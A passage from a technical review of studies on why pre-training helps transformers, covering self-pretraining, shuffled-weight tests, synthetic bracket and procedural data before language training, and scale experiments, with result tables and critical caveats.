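Krishna and colleagues list linguistic knowledge and better starting statistics as possible explanations, but their experiments cannot distinguish between the two. They also acknowledge that pre-training on large corpora does transfer knowledge in other settings, such as when GPT-3 performs tasks without fine-tuning.

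### Why labels may be a poor teacher of attention

*Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) studied why pre-training on a task's own data helps. This pre-training raised accuracy from 65% to 89% on a text classification task, and from 50% to 72% on small photographs fed in as sequences of pixels. The paper traced much of the improvement to attention. On the photographs, a network without pre-training did slightly better with its attention weights frozen at their random values than with them trained, so it evidently learned little from the labels about where to attend.

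In a single-layer network, the pre-trained query and key matrices, which determine the attention scores, were enough to produce the entire gain on photographs. Accuracy was 48.6% from random weights, 60.3% with all the pre-trained weights, 60.7% with only the pre-trained query and key matrices, and 50.2% with all the pre-trained weights except those matrices.

A two-token example shows how training on labels can fail to shape attention. Suppose each token takes half its information from itself and half from the other, and the classifier uses the average of the two results. If each token instead takes 60% from itself and 40% from the other, the average stays the same, so the classifier's error is the same for both patterns. Predicting hidden tokens does distinguish such patterns, because the network has to get each position right separately. Coser and colleagues prove a general version of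 this for small changes from even attention. BERT usually classifies from the vector of one special token instead of an average, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

This result supports the idea that pre-training provides a better starting point, but not that matching the distribution of the pre-trained weights is enough to get the benefit. In a simple artificial task, pre-training barely changed the distribution of values in the query and key matrices, but it did change the relationship between the two matrices. Drawing new values from the same distribution would destroy that relationship.

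### Shuffled weights and other recent tests

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tested the weight statistics more strictly. They pre-trained tiny GPT-2-type networks on artificial data, shuffled the trained weights within each layer, and then trained the networks on simple algorithmic tasks. Shuffling keeps the same values but changes their positions. In the retrieval task, the network reads 30 pairs of symbols and has to recall the partner of one of them.

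| Task | Trained weights | Shuffled weights | Random weights | Share kept after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 98.9 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 7% |
| Addition | 87.8 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 7% |
| Addition, digits reversed | 90.1 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 47% |
| Sorting | 98.7 | 94.2 | 82.7 | 72% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that rescaling cannot explain the benefits. Their results support this for retrieval and ordinary addition, but on sorting, most of the gain remains after the weights are shuffled. The reversed-addition scores are too noisy to be evidence either way, with a standard deviation of 23 points for both shuffled and random weights. An earlier workshop paper, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), also found that shuffling greatly reduced performance on retrieval and addition.

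*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) repeated both the shuffling and Wu and colleagues' method of redrawing the weights, using a test task that required following a chain of up to four links. Both kinds of altered weights did somewhat better than ordinary random weights, but neither came close to the near-perfect accuracy of the intact weights, especially on longer chains.

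The size of the starting weights can account for all of a reported gain. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced an experiment in which a 400-million-weight model trained on artificial data before ordinary text. The artificial data recorded a grid of cells changing according to fixed rules, and training on it improved perplexity by 5.4%. Lowering the standard deviation of the initial word embeddings from 1 to 0.02 improved perplexity by 9.0% in the model trained without artificial data. With the lower standard deviation, adding the artificial data made no measurable difference.

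Garbers and Oh (2026), in *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining*, gave a GPT-2-type network random weights that imitated the typical sizes of weights at each depth in models pre-trained on natural language, then trained it on 6 billion tokens. Perplexity was between 21.9 and 22.2, compared with 21.7 for standard random weights. Copying the actual weights of a Chinese GPT-2, apart from its word embeddings, also gave 21.7. Even real pre-trained weights had no advantage on this measure after so much training, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether imitating weight statistics helps when training data is scarce.

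A better starting point can also be one specific skill. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a network on natural language, reset its word embeddings, output layer and tokenizer, and trained it on language again. They traced most of its early advantage to an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, once "Mao Zedong" has appeared, the circuit predicts "Zedong" after the next "Mao".

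After 30 million words of the second training stage, a network that started with this circuit and otherwise random weights showed about 80% of the full gain. A hand-built circuit containing no information about any language gave the full gain. The advantage faded with further training, as the network that started from entirely random weights formed its own circuit.

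## Adding synthetic data before ordinary language pre-training

Artificial data can teach a network useful skills, such as copying or finding an earlier token, but so can ordinary text. The experiments with integers and nonsense words mostly used artificial data in place of language. More recent studies add a short stage of artificial data before full training on text, a method known as pre-pretraining. They test whether this stage still helps a network that then trains on plenty of text, and whether the advantage lasts.

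A network that trains on synthetic data first gets more training than one that trains only on the main text, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the synthetic data. The added stage may also restart the learning rate, which usually rises gradually at the beginning of each stage. A fairer control first trains for the same number of updates on additional ordinary text, in a separate stage. If the network trained on synthetic data outperforms this control, extra computation cannot explain the benefit.

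### Brackets that cross

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained left-to-right models with 160 million weights on about 665 million tokens of web text. Some of the models first trained on one of four artificial languages. Three consisted of brackets, and the fourth repeated a random sequence, as in 123123. The most useful one had many types of bracket, which could cross:

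( [ { ] ) }

After the first three symbols, three brackets are open, and any of them may close next. Once "]" has appeared, only ")" and "}" are left. If the brackets had to nest, they could close only in the order "}", "]", ")".

Crossing brackets are easier to check than nested ones. A program can count each type separately, checking that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the two counts are equal at the end. For nested brackets, it also has to remember the order in which they opened. 20 opening brackets of two types can come in $2^{20}$ orders, so storing the order takes 20 bits, while storing the number of each type takes fewer than 5. Hu and colleagues proposed that the best artificial language has hierarchical structure but is simple enough for a transformer to learn a rule that also works on longer sequences. In their view, crossing brackets meet both conditions.

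The table shows the results for the 160-million-weight models. Loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. The last column gives the loss on short passages in which a list of words appears twice.

| First stage | Loss on web text | BLiMP accuracy | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0 | 3.393 |
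| Web text (control) | 3.754 | 71.0 | 3.354 |
| Crossing brackets | 3.741 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| Nested brackets, many types | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| Nested brackets, one type | 3.760 | 71.7 | 3.373 |
| Repeated sequence | 3.792 | 71.4 | 3.341 |
| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2 | 3.409 |

The text control alone improved loss by two thirds as much as crossing brackets did. By the paper's measure of efficiency, each step on crossing brackets replaced 7.15 steps on the main text, and each step of the control replaced 6.65. Over the whole run, the savings were about 31% and 28%. At this size, a separate first stage of ordinary text was therefore enough to get most of the saving.

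A model with 1 billion weights, trained first on brackets, needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the brackets, to reach the loss that an identical model without this first stage reached after 1.63 billion. That is 33% fewer tokens, but some of the reduction may come from having an extra stage at all, since the comparison model had none.

The gains in grammar are small. Training first on crossing brackets raised accuracy on BLiMP, the test of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, by 0.8 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.1 in the scores without a first stage. The improvement on repeated lists is much clearer, at 0.096 with standard deviations of no more than 0.012.

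Training on nested brackets of many types saved almost exactly as much text as training on crossing ones, but took twice as many steps. This somewhat supports the idea that an easily learned rule is more efficient. Further training on brackets made the models worse at learning English.

The rule that every bracket must close also matters. Hu and colleagues generated imitations of the crossing-bracket data that reproduced how often single symbols, pairs or runs of three occurred, but did not enforce this rule. All the imitations worked less well than the original data, although the one based on runs of three came closest.

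### Attention heads that carry over

To find out whether the network reuses what it learned from brackets, Hu and colleagues took four steps:

1. Train a network on crossing brackets.
2. Find the half of its attention heads that best preserves its ability to predict brackets.
3. Train the whole network on English.
4. Switch off the other half of the heads and test the network on English.

The network predicted English better with only the bracket heads active than with a random half of its heads or the half rejected in the second step, but not as well as with all its heads. The heads that had learned to process brackets therefore remained important for English.

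Hu and colleagues suggest that these heads represent the hierarchical structure of sentences. To support this, they found that switching off the other heads hurt performance on word forms more than on syntax and meaning. But a head that finds an earlier bracket could also help find an earlier word, so the test does not show that the transferred ability is grammatical.

### Sorting, merging and stacking

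Jiang and colleagues, who showed that shuffling trained weights removes much of their value, also compared a wider range of artificial tasks. In one, the network merges "1 2" and "2 3" into "1 2 3". In another, it sorts a list. A third simulates a stack. Given "1 2 3 remove", the network writes the remaining items from top to bottom, "2 1". Other tasks include reversing a sequence, deleting a chosen token, and predicting how a row of cells changes under a fixed rule.

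No synthetic task was best for everything. In the tiny networks from the weight-shuffling experiment, training first on four types of nested brackets raised accuracy on the retrieval task from 11% to 98%. It lowered accuracy on addition with reversed digits from 76% to 36%, although addition accuracy without the bracket training varied widely between runs.

The researchers then trained GPT-2-type models with about 124 million weights on web text, code or mathematics problems. After a short synthetic stage, the models needed 55% of the web text, 67% of the code and 86% of the mathematics to reach the same loss as without that stage. The synthetic stage used 2.1 million tokens for text and code and 10.4 million for mathematics. A model with 1.3 billion weights needed 66% of the web text and 75% of the code.

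The comparison models had no first stage. The 124-million-parameter models also started their main training at the full learning rate, without the usual warmup, so a short first stage of ordinary text might have helped them too. The savings are therefore weaker evidence for artificial data than they would be if the comparison models had first trained on ordinary text.

Jiang and colleagues also tested which parts of the network account for the benefit. After the synthetic stage, they kept either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and reset the rest to random values. For Java code without comments, keeping the attention layers worked best. For web text, keeping only the feed-forward layers worked better than keeping everything and reduced the text needed from 55% to 42%. For mathematics and code with comments, keeping the whole network worked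 best.

The result for web text is surprising, because researchers usually associate feed-forward layers with stored facts, and a model learns no facts about the world by sorting numbers. It is also hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' emphasis on attention heads. The two studies used different artificial data for their main results, so which part of the network is useful may depend on the task.

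### From 500 million to 7 billion weights

These models were small and trained on little text by current standards, so their advantage might have disappeared with more training. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested models with 500 million, 1 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion weights. Models of the three smaller sizes trained on 21 billion tokens from each of four text collections, some of which included code and mathematics. The synthetic stage used about 1 billion tokens, and the control models trained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text instead.

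Their main measure is the average score on ten benchmarks of reading, science, common sense and word prediction. The table shows the change relative to a model with no first stage, averaged over the four text collections.

| Weights | Crossing brackets | Text control |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| 1 billion | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| 3 billion | +1.3 | +0.2 |

Here the control performs about as well as the model without a first stage, so extra training explains little of the gain. The researchers ran most settings only once, but they ran the most important one, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a collection called Marin, with three random seeds. Training on brackets first added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points.

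The gain persisted with longer training. After 100 billion tokens, the 3-billion-weight model with the synthetic stage still led the one without it by 1.2 points on Marin and 1.6 points on web text alone. On Marin, it scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without the synthetic stage scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that training on brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens. This estimate is coarse because it comes from comparing checkpoints 21 billion tokens apart.

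The 7-billion-weight model gained less, averaging 0.6 points, but its largest gain (1.0 point) came at the end of its training on 75.5 billion tokens. The longer runs had no control that used extra text instead of brackets, so the best evidence that brackets help more than extra text comes from the 21-billion-token experiments.

Brackets did not help with every text collection. With OLMo3, which includes many academic papers, the 1-billion-weight model lost 0.5 points and the 3-billion-weight model gained nothing. The share of mathematics does not seem to be the reason, since raising it from 1.3% to 17% in Marin left the gain at about 2 points. Removing all web text, however, reduced the gain to 0.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues leave the OLMo3 result unexplained.

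Other 2026 studies have reported different benefits. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on logical derivations and then on 100 billion tokens of text. It reached 80% average accuracy on 17 small language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than a model without the first stage needed. But the researchers included only tasks on which at least one model with a symbolic first stage had reached 80%. *Synthetic Pre-pre-training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a synthetic stage makes models less sensitive to noise in the text that follows.

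### Grammar or retrieval

Yamaguchi and colleagues reject the idea that brackets help by preparing a network for grammar. If brackets worked this way, BLiMP scores should rise along with the benchmark scores. To separate real changes from fluctuations, they averaged results over the second half of training and called a gain stable if it exceeded its standard deviation across checkpoints. Of the 12 combinations of model size and text collection, 10 had a stable gain on the benchmarks, but only one did on BLiMP.

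In the longer runs, the synthetic stage improved BLiMP scores at only 4 of 14 checkpoints. At the end of training on web text, the model with that stage was 15.5 points behind on BLiMP and 1.6 points ahead on the benchmarks. The large BLiMP gap mainly reflects how unstable these scores can be, and most of the instability came from questions about meaning. Scores for word forms and syntax were steadier, but the gain from brackets on those was at most one point in 19 of 24 comparisons.

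The paper's alternative explanation is that training on brackets improves long-range retrieval, the ability to find a specific item much earlier in the text. Training on brackets lowered the loss on repeated lists in all 12 combinations, and 7 of these improvements were stable. The benchmark gains were also largest on tasks that depend on an earlier passage, such as predicting the last word of a story.

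To test this explanation, the researchers tried other artificial data with the 3-billion-weight model. One version added markers showing which brackets belonged together. Another recorded a changing grid of cells, a kind of data that Stern and colleagues also tested. The last was the Set task, in which the network removes duplicates from a list. The table shows changes relative to training without a first stage, averaged over the four text collections.

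| First stage | Ten benchmarks | BLiMP | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 | −0.063 |
| Brackets with markers | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Changing grid | +1.2 | +1.3 | −0.082 |
| Removing duplicates | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |
| Ordinary text (control) | +0.2 | +0.7 | −0.021 |

The changing grid has no grammar, but it helped about as much as brackets did. The text control improved BLiMP slightly more than crossing brackets did, but it hardly helped on the benchmarks. Both results are evidence against the grammatical explanation.

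The evidence for retrieval is weaker. The repeated-list test averages the loss over the whole passage, not just the second list, so a model that predicts text better in general will also improve on it. When the researchers repeated the Marin experiment with new seeds, one of the three runs showed no improvement on this test.

Hu and colleagues' repeated sequences are another difficulty, because they show that practice in retrieval is not always enough. To predict the second half of 123123, a network has to find the matching position in the first half, which is very pure retrieval. Training on such sequences improved the loss on repeated lists but made the loss on ordinary web text worse.

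Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that removing duplicates failed because the network only needs to keep track of which numbers it has already read. But the network also has to write the remaining numbers in their original order, which requires finding the next new number in the input. The amount of training may explain the failure better. Jiang and colleagues' models benefited from the same task after a few million tokens, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' models trained on about a billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues also seem to have trained their models to predict the random input numbers, which Jiang and colleagues left out of the loss. Hu and colleagues had already found that training on random integers does harm.

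### Shuffled brackets and molecules

If the content of the artificial data matters, destroying its order should remove the benefit. The most direct test comes from chemistry. In *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction*, Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with about 44 million weights to fill in hidden tokens, first in artificial sequences and then in 250,000 molecules written as strings of symbols, such as CCO for ethanol. They then fine-tuned it to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, using a dataset of about 4,000 molecules.

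Reversal was the best artificial task, reducing the final prediction error by 4.8%, compared with 3.5% for crossing brackets. In a reversal sequence such as BCAFED.DEFACB, the network uses the letters before the dot to recover hidden letters after it. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each bracket sequence, the error was 2.5% higher than without any synthetic stage. Shuffling kept the same tokens, frequencies and sequence lengths, so these properties cannot explain the benefit of the ordered brackets.

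The researchers also ran the shuffling test without the stage of training on molecules, and shuffling removed the benefit of all five artificial tasks. The gains are uneven, though. On a second dataset, reversal reduced the error by 1.9% and crossing brackets increased it slightly. On a third, with only 642 molecules, four of the five tasks made the results worse. The researchers repeated fine-tuning with several seeds, but ran each earlier stage only once.

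Shuffling did far more damage here than in Sinha and colleagues' experiments on English, probably because the co-occurrence information that survives shuffling is useful only if the same words appear in later tasks. Shuffled artificial data can still help, as Chiang and Lee's flat pairs did on GLUE, especially in matching words between two texts. Tasks with a single molecule as input involve no such matching.

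Too much synthetic training was harmful here as well. Without the molecule stage, 6,000 steps on nested brackets of 128 types reduced the error by 9.6%, but 24,000 steps increased it by 13.3%. Keeping only the attention layers reduced or delayed such losses. Friedemann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns generally useful processing and then becomes too specialised in the artificial task.

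### How far the results apply to BERT

Unlike BERT, all the models in these studies except the molecular encoder predict text from left to right. Researchers mostly test them without fine-tuning, by measuring their loss or the probability they assign to each possible answer. An advantage in retrieval may matter less after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can also teach a network to match words.

The benefit of a synthetic stage probably depends on the amount of labelled data. In the molecular study, the advantage of nested brackets over random initialisation shrank steadily as the number of labelled molecules in one dataset grew from 1,000 to about 108,000. A synthetic stage might therefore help BERT more on a small GLUE task such as RTE than on a large one such as MNLI, but none of these studies tested this on a BERT-type model of English. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a left-to-right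 model on GLUE and report that the benefit persisted, although its scores on CoLA and MRPC were slightly lower than without the synthetic stage.

The token savings also don't measure the share of gain retained. A 33% saving means that a model reaches a given loss with 33% fewer tokens, not that brackets provide a third of the benefit of English. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, every model still read at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary text, and the brackets usually added one to two points.

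A network's layers can learn something useful from artificial data even when none of the word embeddings carry over, and this is the finding most likely to apply to BERT. Jiang and colleagues replaced the embeddings before training on text, and Friedemann and colleagues never trained them on the artificial data. The scale study is also a reason to be cautious about explaining Chiang and Lee's results in terms of grammar, since data with a bracket-like structure can improve task scores without making a model reliably better at grammar.
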